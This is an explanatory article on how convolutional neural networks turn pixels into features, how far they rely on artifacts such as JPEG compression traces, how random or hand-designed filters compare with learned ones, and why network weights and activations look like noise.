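# What convolutional neural networks learn from images, and how far they rely on noise and artifacts

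## How a convolutional network turns pixels into features

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that guesses what an image shows by passing its pixels through layers of filters, which are small grids of numbers. Engineers used CNNs to read characters as early as the 1990s. In 2012, a deep CNN beat the best earlier results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). CNNs then became the standard tool of computer vision, though a newer design, the transformer, has since taken over part of the field.

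Designers choose how many filters a CNN has and how large they are, while training sets the numbers inside them and so determines which patterns the network uses. A trained CNN can classify photographs very well, yet its filters and internal responses often look like static when displayed as images. Some of the patterns that affect its answers also have little to do with the object in the picture, such as the grass behind a cow or the effects of a compression program's quality setting. Experiments are needed to find out how far CNNs rely on such patterns, and they are hard to judge without understanding how the network works.

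### One small image through two layers

A grayscale image is a grid of numbers. Take one of six by six pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, that shows a white block in the top left:

```
1 1 1 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A filter (or kernel) is a smaller grid, and the numbers in it are its weights. Princeton University's *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of course notes, has this one for vertical edges:

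```
1 0 -1
1 0 -1
1 0 -1
```

The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the nine products. The patch that starts at row 2, column 2 has the rows 1 1 0, 1 1 0 and 0 0 0. Each of its upper two rows gives 1×1 + 0×1 − 1×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0, so the total is 2. The network then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The result is 0 on a patch of even brightness because the positive and negative products cancel.

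The filter fits into four positions across and four down, so the results form a 4×4 grid, the feature map. The same filter turned on its side responds to horizontal edges, and the two together give two maps:

```
vertical edges     horizontal edges
0 3 3 0            0 0 0 0
0 2 2 0            3 2 1 0
0 1 1 0            3 2 1 0
0 0 0 0            0 0 0 0
```

The next layer takes these two maps as its input channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. Each filter covers all of its input channels, so a 3×3 filter on a colour photograph has 27 weights, plus a bias, a number the network adds to the sum. A filter and the map it produces form a unit, and the pattern a unit responds to is a feature.

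Each filter is followed by a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It changes nothing in this example, but if the block were black on white, the vertical-edge filter would give −3 where it now gives 3, and ReLU would turn that into 0. The network needs a step like this because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without it a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

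Now for the second layer. Let its filter be one position wide, with a weight of 1 on each channel and a bias of −3. At every position it adds the two maps and subtracts 3, and after ReLU one number is left:

```
0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
```

That 1 belongs to the patch centred on the corner of the block. Two edge detectors and a threshold together detect corners, although no grid of weights in the network is shaped like a corner. MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, another set of course notes, describes the same build-up using one filter for vertical bars, one for horizontal bars, and a filter above them for combinations of the two.

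Pooling shrinks the map. Max pooling, the most common kind, slides a window over the map and keeps the largest number in the window at each position. With 2×2 windows that move two positions at a time, the 4×4 map becomes a 2×2 grid with a 1 in its top left cell. Pooling is meant to make the output less sensitive to small shifts, but this works inconsistently. The pooled grid stays the same if the block is one pixel narrower, but the 1 moves to the next cell if the block is one pixel wider. MIT's notes describe the same limitation for max pooling in general.

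The distance a window moves at each step is its stride. For an input i pixels wide, a filter k wide, a stride s and a border of p added zeros on each side (padding), Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. That makes (6 − 3)/1 + 1 = 4 for the first layer above and (4 − 2)/2 + 1 = 2 for the pooling. Padding prevents slow erosion at the borders: in an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 filters without it cut a 240×240 image down to 200×200, a loss of 30% of the area.

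Each number in a deep layer depends on a region of the original image, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that region for a simple chain of layers. The width is 1 plus a contribution from each layer, equal to k − 1 multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the width of the layer's filter or pooling window. In the toy network, each pooled number depends on a patch 4 pixels wide. Three layers of 3×3 filters give a receptive field 7 pixels wide at stride 1 and 15 at stride 2. These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has any real effect. A unit whose theoretical field covers a whole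 object may therefore respond to only part of it in practice.

The last layer is the classifier, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the toy network has to tell blocks from vertical stripes. Let the score for "block" be 4 times the sum of the four pooled numbers, minus 2, and fix the score for "stripe" at 0. The image above then scores 2 for "block". The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives "block" a probability of 0.88. A white stripe from top to bottom has no corner, so its score for "block" is −2 and the probability is 0.12.

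### How training sets the weights

The weights above are hand-picked. In a real network they start out as random numbers, and training changes them in small steps. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on labelled examples. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. For the block above, that probability is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13. If the probability were 0.12, the loss would be 2.13.

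The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one pass by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. For a weight in a filter, the entry sums the contributions from every position the filter visited. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with other images, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. In the toy network, the classifier's weight on the top left pooled cell has a gradient of −0.12, so a step size of 0.1 moves it from 4 to about 4.012.

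The classifier's other three weights have a gradient of zero because their cells contain zeros. If every block in the training set were in the top left, those three weights would never change, and the answer for a block in the bottom right would depend on the random starting values. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss on the training images, so nothing in the procedure distinguishes "a block" from "a block in the top left".

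A CNN applies the same filter at every position in the image. This is its main advantage over a fully connected network, where each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. A wide enough fully connected network could imitate any CNN. But Princeton University's notes show that, on one constructed task, the number of examples such a network needs under standard training grows with the square of the number of input values, while a simple CNN needs only a fixed number.

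### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not take this shortcut, by design. This is true of the convolutional layers, but the classifier after them can still use location if it has a separate weight for each position, as the small network did.

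An in-distribution test uses new images collected in the same way as the training images, usually by splitting one collection at random. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ in some systematic way. For the stars and moons, at least three rules pass the in-distribution test: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). In-distribution testing cannot show which one a network uses. A test set with random sizes rules out pixel counting but not location, so an out-of-distribution test is informative only about the cues it changes.

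Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which images they work on. Rules that use uninformative features fail even on the training images. Overfitting rules work on the training images but fail on new ones from the same source. Shortcut rules work on these in-distribution test images but fail on images from outside the distribution, while the intended rule works on both. Their standard example is a network that recognises cows on pasture but misses them on a beach.

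### Fine detail and the JPEG grid

Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness varies across an image. A clear sky is nearly all low frequency, while hair, gravel and sharp edges have a lot of high frequency. People don't easily notice small losses in the high frequencies, and JPEG, the most popular format for photographs, saves most of its space by storing them less precisely. The Joint Photographic Experts Group wrote the standard, which CCITT published as *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images* (1992).

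A JPEG encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The divisors are usually larger for fine patterns, and lower quality settings increase them. A fine pattern of strength 12 with a divisor of 40 gives 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears. A coarse pattern of strength 203 with a divisor of 16 rounds to 13, which decodes to 208. Many encoders also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which is called chroma subsampling.

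The encoder rounds each block separately, so brightness can jump slightly where two blocks meet, leaving a faint grid with lines eight pixels apart. People do not see this grid at high quality settings, but an edge filter like the one above responds weakly all along it.

### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is a pattern that the capture, storage, editing or collection of an image put there, as opposed to the thing in front of the camera. Artifacts have several origins:

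- The sensor and lens leave grain, blur and distortion, along with tiny differences in sensitivity between pixels that repeat in every photograph from the same camera.
- Compression leaves the block grid, and resizing and sharpening leave regular traces of their own.
- People and machines add markings and text, such as watermarks, date stamps, rulers, or the metal token on an X-ray that gives away the hospital.
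- The background comes along with the object. Grass is a real thing in the scene, but its presence in nearly every cow picture is a fact about how people photograph cows.
- The assembly of the dataset decides which cameras, websites and file settings supplied which classes.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, distinguish two kinds of invisible traces in images. Processing parameters, such as compression, sharpening and resizing, can be changed after the photo is taken, while acquisition parameters, such as camera model, exposure, aperture and focal length, are fixed when it is taken. They examined 47 pretrained networks, including CNNs, and could recover such settings from the internal responses of many of them with accuracy well above chance. This shows that the information is present in those networks, but a separate test is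 needed to show whether it affects their answers.

The last item on the list matters most, because the way a dataset was assembled can correlate any of the others with the label. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million captioned web images that still included their camera settings. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. These unplanned differences are unsurprising given how people photograph such subjects.

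### Noise and artifacts

Strictly random noise carries no information about the label, so knowing the noise does not change the odds that the picture shows an owl. A network can memorise the noise in its training images, but this does not help it classify new ones. An artifact may carry information about the label, depending on the collection. For example, the exact pattern of speckle in a night photograph is random, but cameras produce more speckle in the dark. If most of the owl pictures were taken at night, the amount of speckle predicts "owl".

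Stojnić and colleagues tested this difference by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour). They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and trained ResNet50, a widely used CNN, on the result. At p = 0, every image contained compression traces, but these did not help predict its class. A simple classifier given the trained network's internal responses could identify the JPEG setting at a rate only close to chance, and less well than when given responses from a network trained on the original ImageNet. As p rose, the setting became easier to identify and interfered more with object recognition. The network therefore became sensitive to the compression traces because they were tied to the label, not merely because they were present.

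When the planted ties were weak, the network became more sensitive to compression, but its accuracy on ordinary test images did not noticeably drop. When the ties were strong, accuracy on ordinary images fell, while accuracy on test images with the same ties rose. Someone who tested only on images with those ties would have concluded that the network was improving.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small to see, computed to change a network's prediction. It may look like random noise, but it is tailored to the network, and random noise of the same strength seldom has the same effect.

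### Three claims that people run together

When discussing noise in CNNs, people often confuse three claims: a feature looks like noise to a person, a network's accuracy depends on an artifact, and a network has learned nothing meaningful, meaning that none of its features helps distinguish the things in the pictures. Each claim can be true while the other two are false.

| Case | A feature looks like noise | Accuracy depends on an artifact | Nothing meaningful learned |
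|---|---|---|---|
| A sound object classifier with filters that look like speckle | yes | no | no |
| A cow classifier that relies on grass | no | yes | no |
| A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel | no | no | yes |

The corner detector in the toy network shows how the top row can come about. Displayed as a picture, its filter is two identical grey squares, with no hint that it detects corners. In a network with 64 channels, a 3×3 filter in the second layer appears as 64 small patches of mixed greys, which make sense only to someone who knows what each channel represents. The patches are hard to interpret because of how the filter is displayed, so we can't judge what the filter does from how they look.

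The cow classifier relies on grass, which is plainly visible in the images. The network has learned a real feature, since a grass detector can work on any lawn, but that feature doesn't identify cows. Geirhos and colleagues give the white-pixel rule as an example of an uninformative feature. The rule is easy to understand and doesn't depend on an artifact, but it can't distinguish stars from moons because both contain white pixels.

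The claims can also both be true. The strongly tied ResNet50's accuracy depended on a cue that people could not see. Changing the compression of the test images and measuring the change in accuracy revealed this dependence, which pictures of the filters could not have shown.

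## Learned filters compared with hand-designed and random ones

An engineer can write an edge filter by hand or fill a network with random weights in minutes. Training takes far longer and needs labelled images. Researchers have therefore replaced the learned filters in CNNs with hand-designed or random ones and measured how much accuracy the networks lose.

### From designed features to learned ones

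In 1969, Kunihiko Fukushima described a layered network for pattern recognition. He designed its filters by hand, using the mammalian visual system as his model. His 1979 neocognitron learned its filters from unlabelled examples. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a CNN to read handwritten digits in postal codes, using backpropagation to adjust its filters based on its errors on labelled images.

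Through the 2000s, most computer vision systems for photographs still used hand-designed descriptors such as SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). Both divide a region of the image into small cells, measure how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions, and store the results as a list of numbers. Researchers trained only the classifier that took these lists as input. In *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) still called learning good features automatically a major question for the field.

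AlexNet, a CNN by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, beat the earlier ImageNet results in 2012. Its top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed descriptors, had a top-5 error of 26.2%.

We can't tell from the margin how much the filters contributed, because the AlexNet entry averaged the predictions of seven large networks, two of which had first trained on a bigger collection of 15 million images. A fair test has to compare systems that differ only in their filters.

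### How images shape a filter

Before training, the lower filters are "empty", in the words of the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026): they do not look for edges yet. To see how they come to do so, take a row of pixels x and a filter with two weights, w₁ and w₂. At position p, the filter gives the response

y_p = w₁·x_p + w₂·x_{p+1}.

Backpropagation supplies an error signal δ_p for each position, which is the rate at which the loss changes as y_p rises. If δ_p is negative, a stronger response at that position would lower the loss. Raising w₁ slightly raises y_p by x_p times as much, so position p contributes δ_p·x_p to the gradient for w₁. In the same way, it contributes δ_p·x_{p+1} to the gradient for w₂. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so the contributions add up:

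gradient = Σ_p δ_p · (x_p, x_{p+1}).

The pair in brackets is the patch of the image under the filter, so the gradient for a filter is a sum of image patches, each multiplied by the error signal at its position. The same holds for a 3×3 filter, with 3×3 patches.

Suppose the pixels are (2, 2, 5, 5), a dark area next to a lighter one, and the filter starts at (0, 0). The filter fits in three positions, over the patches (2, 2), (2, 5) and (5, 5). If the error signal is −1 at the middle position and 0 at the others, the gradient is −1 × (2, 5) = (−2, −5). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size, so a step size of 0.1 gives the filter (0.2, 0.5), which is one tenth of the middle patch.

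This filter is not an edge detector yet. It gives 2.9 on the patch it copied but 3.5 on (5, 5), because that patch is brighter. Now suppose that weaker responses on either side of the edge would also lower the loss, so the error signals are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The gradient becomes (1.5, −1.5), and the same step gives the filter (−0.15, 0.15), which responds with 0.45 at the edge and 0 on both even patches. The update produces an edge detector here because it adds patches where a stronger response would lower the loss and subtracts patches where a weaker one would.

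After many steps of plain gradient descent, a first-layer filter equals its random starting values plus a weighted sum of patches from the training images. Deeper filters also add up patches, but from the feature maps below them. The update rule doesn't depend on whether a patch is meaningful. If the error signal is negative wherever the border of a JPEG block appears, training adds that border to the filter just as it would add the outline of an ear. Patches that help in many images add up, which is partly why training picks up strong and regular cues first.

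When a network is trained on natural photographs, its first layer usually learns Gabor filters and blobs of colour. A Gabor filter is a set of short stripes that fade out towards the sides, and it responds to edges of one orientation and width. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, note that both kinds of filter appear with different datasets and even different training objectives, and that researchers who get anything else suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. Filters in deeper layers look much less orderly.

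Although learned first-layer filters usually look like edge detectors, training can evidently improve a network without making its filters look more like them. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) examined small CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours, without clear stripes. A score for how Gabor-like the filters were averaged 1.73 before training and 1.99 after backpropagation, a difference smaller than the spread within each group (about 0.5).

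### Random filters in small networks

In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) passed images through one layer of random filters followed by pooling, and trained only a linear classifier on the output. The images came from Caltech-101, a small collection with 101 kinds of object. The classifier reached 53% accuracy, and the same design with trained filters reached 54.2%.

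In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) set out to explain this result. They analysed square pooling, in which a unit squares a filter's responses at neighbouring positions and adds them up. They found that, among image patches of equal overall strength, the one that excites such a unit most is a set of regular stripes, even if the filter looks like static.

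The proof uses the fact that any grid of numbers, including a random one, is a mixture of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Write F(ω) for the strength of wave ω in the filter and X(ω) for its strength in the patch. If the filter wraps around at the borders, the pooled response is, up to a constant,

Σ_ω |F(ω)|² · |X(ω)|².

The patch's total strength is fixed, so the unit responds most when all of it goes into the filter's strongest wave. Suppose the filter contains three waves with strengths 1, 1.2 and 0.9. A patch split evenly among them scores about 1.08, while a patch made only of the second wave scores 1.44. A random filter nearly always has one wave at least slightly stronger than the rest, and the unit responds most to that wave. The position of the stripes doesn't matter, because the unit adds up responses from all positions. Ordinary filters don't wrap around, but Saxe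 and colleagues prove that stripes are still close to the best patch, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a patch n pixels wide.

A filter with random weights looks like noise, but when followed by pooling, it roughly detects stripes at one scale and orientation, wherever they appear. This does not depend on any noise in the images.

The theory depends on using the same filter everywhere, and Saxe and colleagues tested how much this affects accuracy. They built networks with 11 combinations of filter size, pooling size and stride, and compared each with a version that had a different random filter at every location. Sharing the filter improved accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, and by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Both tests used small grey versions of the images.

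On the NORB benchmark, a single layer of random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, slightly above the 94.4% that Jarrett and colleagues had reported for a trained CNN, though other trained systems reached 96% to 97%. Training improved every design that Saxe and colleagues tried, but many trained networks were still less accurate than random ones with better-chosen filter sizes and pooling. Designs that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training, so they proposed using random weights to search for a good design, which was about 30 times faster than training each candidate.

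These networks had only one layer of filters. Yosinski and colleagues tested random filters in an eight-layer network of the AlexNet type on ImageNet, fixing the first n layers at random values and training the rest. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was close to guessing with three or more. They caution that this result may not hold generally, because the network with three random layers failed to learn even its training images, and other settings might have worked. They also suggest that trained networks had little advantage on Caltech-101 partly because they overfitted such a small collection, which would make the early results with random filters look better than they were.

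### Wavelets in place of learned filters

Researchers have returned to hand-designed filters since AlexNet. Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat designed the scattering network, a CNN whose filters are wavelets, which are short waves that fade out at both ends. The wavelets come in a fixed range of sizes and orientations, and none are learned from images. The network takes the magnitude of each filter's response, filters the resulting maps with wavelets again, and averages over a neighbourhood.

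In *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013), two layers of wavelet scattering gave about the same accuracy on the Caltech collections as two layers of a network trained on ImageNet. *Efficient Convolutional Network Learning using Parametric Log based Dual-Tree Wavelet ScatterNet* (2017) replaced the first convolutional layer of two well-known networks with a scattering stage, trained the later layers as usual, and found similar error rates on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101.

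Hand-designed filters can also replace the early layers of a good network on ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) placed a ten-layer ResNet (a type of deep CNN with connections that skip layers) on top of a scattering stage, which uses hand-designed filters. The combination classified 68.7% of test images correctly, compared with 68.9% for an 18-layer ResNet of similar size that learned all its filters, and 56.9% for AlexNet.

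Hand-designed filters can't replace a network's later layers. On CIFAR-10, scattering, which uses fixed wavelet filters, reached 82.3% with only a trained classifier on top, when networks with learned filters were already above 92%. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports a much wider gap on ImageNet, but shows that adding one learned stage narrows it. That stage is a dictionary of patterns from which the network rebuilds the scattering output, and with it the network beat AlexNet.

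Even where wavelets work well, adjusting them through training makes extra filters more useful. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) compared fixed wavelets with wavelets whose shape and direction could change during training. Going from 8 to 16 filters at each scale lowered accuracy with fixed wavelets, but the 16-filter version with adjustable wavelets gave the best results.

Recent work used designed spatial filters in every layer of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. ConvNeXt applies each spatial filter to a single channel, then mixes the channels with separate filters one position wide. Zahra Babaiee and colleagues grouped millions of spatial filters from networks of this kind and reduced them to eight basic shapes, which they call master key filters. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) matched each shape with a simple formula. One is a smooth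 blob, one sharpens the image, and the other six measure brightness differences in various directions. A reduced ConvNeXt whose spatial filters all came from these eight formulas was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own.

The eight shapes came from trained networks, and the researchers fitted their formulas to them afterwards, so this does not show that engineers could have skipped the training. Similar filters had been derived from first principles in scale-space theory, the branch of mathematics behind the formulas, but only for the first layer. The networks also still had to learn how to mix channels, which is where much of the learning in such networks takes place.

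### Networks that rescale or mix random filters

A network whose filters are all random can still learn if training can scale and shift their responses. Many CNNs follow each filter with batch normalisation (BatchNorm), which rescales the filter's responses to a standard range, multiplies them by a number γ and adds a number β. Training normally sets γ and β along with the filters. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only γ and β and froze everything else, including the final classifier, at its random starting values.

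A 110-layer ResNet trained in this way reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with under half a percent of its 1.7 million parameters trainable. Guessing gives 10%, and the same network reached 93.3% when all its parameters were trained. Accuracy rose to 82% with 866 layers, because more layers provide more random features to choose from. To test whether any equally large set of trainable parameters would do as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel instead of γ and β, but the best result was only 56%.

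The values of γ explain part of this success. Training moved a quarter to a half of these values close to zero, which switches those channels off. In effect, training selected useful features from a random collection and discarded others.

Selecting among random filters works less well on ImageNet. A 200-layer ResNet with only γ and β trained had the correct label among its top five guesses for 32% of images. Training the final classifier as well raised the best result to 57%. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* reports 94% for a fully trained ResNet of the same depth.

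In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze the spatial filters, mostly 3×3, at random values but let the 1×1 filters learn. A 1×1 filter covers one position, like the second layer of the toy network, so it can only form weighted sums of the maps below it. Some standard networks, such as ResNet50, place 1×1 filters after their 3×3 filters. On CIFAR-10, these networks lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when their spatial filters stayed random, while networks that don't mix maps this way lost at least 16.

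The reason is that a weighted sum of filter responses equals the response of a weighted sum of filters. Take two random filters, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and mix their responses with weights 0.8 and −0.6. The result is the same as from one filter with the weights

0.8·(1, 2) − 0.6·(3, 1) = (−1, 1),

which detects edges. A 3×3 filter on one channel has nine weights, so nine random filters are almost certain to be enough to build any other. The network's files would still contain only random spatial filters, yet the network would be using edge detectors.

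Steps such as BatchNorm and ReLU usually come between the two layers and interfere with this. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore built a version of an 18-layer ResNet that mixes the responses directly, and varied how many random filters it had. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet, with one training run per entry.

| Spatial filters available for mixing, relative to the original number | Spatial filters frozen at random values | Spatial filters learned |
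|---|---|---|
| No added mixing | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1× | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8× | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64× | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| 128× | 72.3% | not run (out of memory) |

The loss in accuracy nearly disappears when the network has enough random filters to mix. On CIFAR-10, the version with frozen random filters reached 91.9%, against 91.6% for the original network, though the difference is hardly larger than the variation between runs. Gavrikov and Keuper think that random filters constrain the network and so keep it from overfitting.

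Larger filters benefit more from learning. The gap between random and learned filters grew with filter size, up to 9×9, the largest size tested, and the network needed more mixing of random filters to close it. Large learned filters vary mainly at the centre and are nearly constant towards the rim. Mixtures of random filters vary equally everywhere, so they look blurred by comparison.

Gavrikov and Keuper froze the filters, but training still determined how the network combined them. These results therefore don't show that CNNs can do without learning features.

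### Which layers carry over to other tasks

Early layers are easier to replace with wavelets than later ones, which suggests that they are more general. Yosinski and colleagues measured how general layers are by moving them between tasks. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If the new network performed as well as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers were general, at least with respect to B.

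Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on one set of image classes (A) into a network for another set (B). Layers 1 and 2 transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. A control experiment showed that the change of task caused only part of this loss. When the lower layers of the B network were frozen and its upper layers were retrained on B, accuracy also fell, most of all with four or five frozen layers. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and retraining only the upper layers did not restore that fit. This explains most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 came from features specific to the A classes.

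Copied layers also worked less well when the two tasks differed more. In a second split, one half held man-made things and the other natural ones. Copying all seven layers lowered performance by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split, but the copied layers still did better than random ones. Letting the copied layers keep learning improved performance by an average of 1.6% over training on the new task alone, even though that task had more than 600,000 images.

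"General" here means only that a layer transfers from one half of ImageNet (A) to the other (B). Both halves come from the same sources, with the same mix of cameras and file formats, so a filter tuned to the JPEG grid would have transferred as well as an edge filter. Successful transfer therefore does not prove that a layer responds to the things in the pictures.

### How much comes from the architecture

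Learning the filters tends to contribute more as the task gets harder and the network gets deeper, though no single percentage holds for all networks. On the grey CIFAR-10 images used by Saxe and colleagues, a linear classifier on raw pixels reached 28.2%, the best network with random filters 53.2%, and the best trained network 59.5%. The architecture therefore accounted for about 25 of the 31 points gained over raw pixels, and learning the filters for the other 6. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the 18-layer ResNet of Gavrikov and Keuper kept only about half its accuracy when its spatial filters stayed random and it had no added mixing.

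Comparisons with the brain give some support to this division, though the evidence for early vision is shaky. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* found that an untrained network matched activity in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, slightly better than the same network did after training. A follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), reports that this ranking depends on a normalisation convention. Training makes a clearer difference to the match with the inferior temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), predictions from trained networks had an average correlation of 0.355 with activity there, compared with 0.162 for untrained ones. Untrained networks also shared much of their structure with one another,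 so agreement between two networks does not by itself show that they have learned the same thing.

A convolutional network applies local filters across the whole image and pools their responses, which is enough to make even random filters crude detectors of stripes and edges. Training determines which responses matter and how they combine, and it would also be the source of any reliance on an artifact such as the JPEG grid.

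## Why weights, activations and gradients look like noise

People who inspect a trained CNN usually display its weights, its activations (the feature-map responses to a particular image) or a gradient. Here, the gradient measures how fast a class score changes with each pixel, rather than with each weight as in training. All three often look like static, but for different reasons, and the static only sometimes means something went wrong.

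### Weights

A first-layer filter for colour photographs has three channels, so software can show it as a small colour picture, in which an edge filter looks like an edge. From the second layer on, software has to show each filter as one grey patch per channel, so a layer with 256 input channels and 256 filters produces 65,536 patches.

The order of these patches is arbitrary, because swapping two units in one layer and the matching channels in the next leaves the network's output unchanged. Their brightness is nearly as arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that channel by 10 also leaves the output unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10.

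Deep filters normally look noisy, but noise in first-layer filters is more likely to indicate a problem. If training was too short or the step size too small, the image patches added to a filter during training barely change it, and it still looks mostly like its random starting values. If the step size was too large, the updates overshoot and the filter never settles on stable values.

Weak regularisation can also leave noise in the weights. The usual form, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99999 before adding the update. This shrinks the random starting values to about 37% of their original size after 100,000 steps, and to less than 1% after 500,000. Without decay, they never fade. The noise that remains tends to be fine-grained, because neighbouring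 pixels in photographs are usually similar, and smooth patches do little to cancel fine grain.

The simplest check is to save the filters before training and compare them with the trained ones. If a filter's correlation with its starting values is 0.95, about 90% of the variation in its trained weights was there before training. Comparing neighbouring weights also helps. The average squared difference between neighbours is about twice the variance for independent random weights, and much smaller for a smooth filter. For example, the row (−3, −1, 1, 3) has a variance of 5 and an average squared difference of 4. Shuffled into (1, −3, 3, −1), the same weights have an average squared difference of 22.7.

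A network may still be good even if its first layer fails these checks. Gavrikov and Keuper's networks combined frozen random filters into useful ones, and the small CIFAR-10 networks described earlier learned colour patches without clear stripes. A more direct test is to replace the first layer's weights with new random values, retrain the rest of the network, and see whether accuracy falls.

### Activations

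Feature maps get coarser with depth. ResNet50 reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide to maps of 7×7 numbers. When software enlarges a map to the size of the photograph, each number becomes a block 32 pixels wide, so an owl that fills a quarter of the picture covers about a dozen blocks.

Most of those squares may be dark, because ReLU turns every negative response into zero and most places in an image don't contain what a given unit detects. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found that most image positions produced only small activations in InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN that researchers have studied unit by unit. A few isolated bright squares on black are easy to mistake for random noise.

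Display software often makes this worse by stretching the contrast of each map separately, so that its lowest value becomes black and its highest white. Suppose one map has values from 0 to 8, with the 8 on an owl's eye, and another has values from 0 to 0.02 that follow the grain of a blank wall. After stretching, the second map looks like strong noise, although it may contribute almost nothing to the answer. Using one scale for all maps avoids this, but units can differ in scale for no good reason, as the factor of 10 above showed. Comparing each response with that unit's usual range over many images is safer.

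### Several features in one unit

Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to interpret even when visualized well because they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units.

Take three features (wheels, fur and sky) and only two units. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the ReLU after these units, so that their responses can be negative. Let a wheel produce the responses (0.5, 0.87), fur (0.5, −0.87) and sky (−1, 0). As arrows in a plane, these three pairs point 120 degrees apart. The next layer can detect wheels by using the wheel's own pair as weights, followed by ReLU:

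- On a wheel, it gets 0.5×0.5 + 0.87×0.87 = 1.
- On fur, it gets 0.5×0.5 − 0.87×0.87 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.
- On sky, it gets 0.5×(−1) + 0.87×0 = −0.5, which also becomes 0.

Detectors for fur and sky work in the same way, so two units can store three features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time. If a wheel and fur appear together, the responses add up to (1, 0) and the wheel and fur detectors each give 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features appear, the responses cancel and every detector gives 0. The arrangement works well for rare features, because if each is present at one position in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide at only about 3 positions in 10,000.

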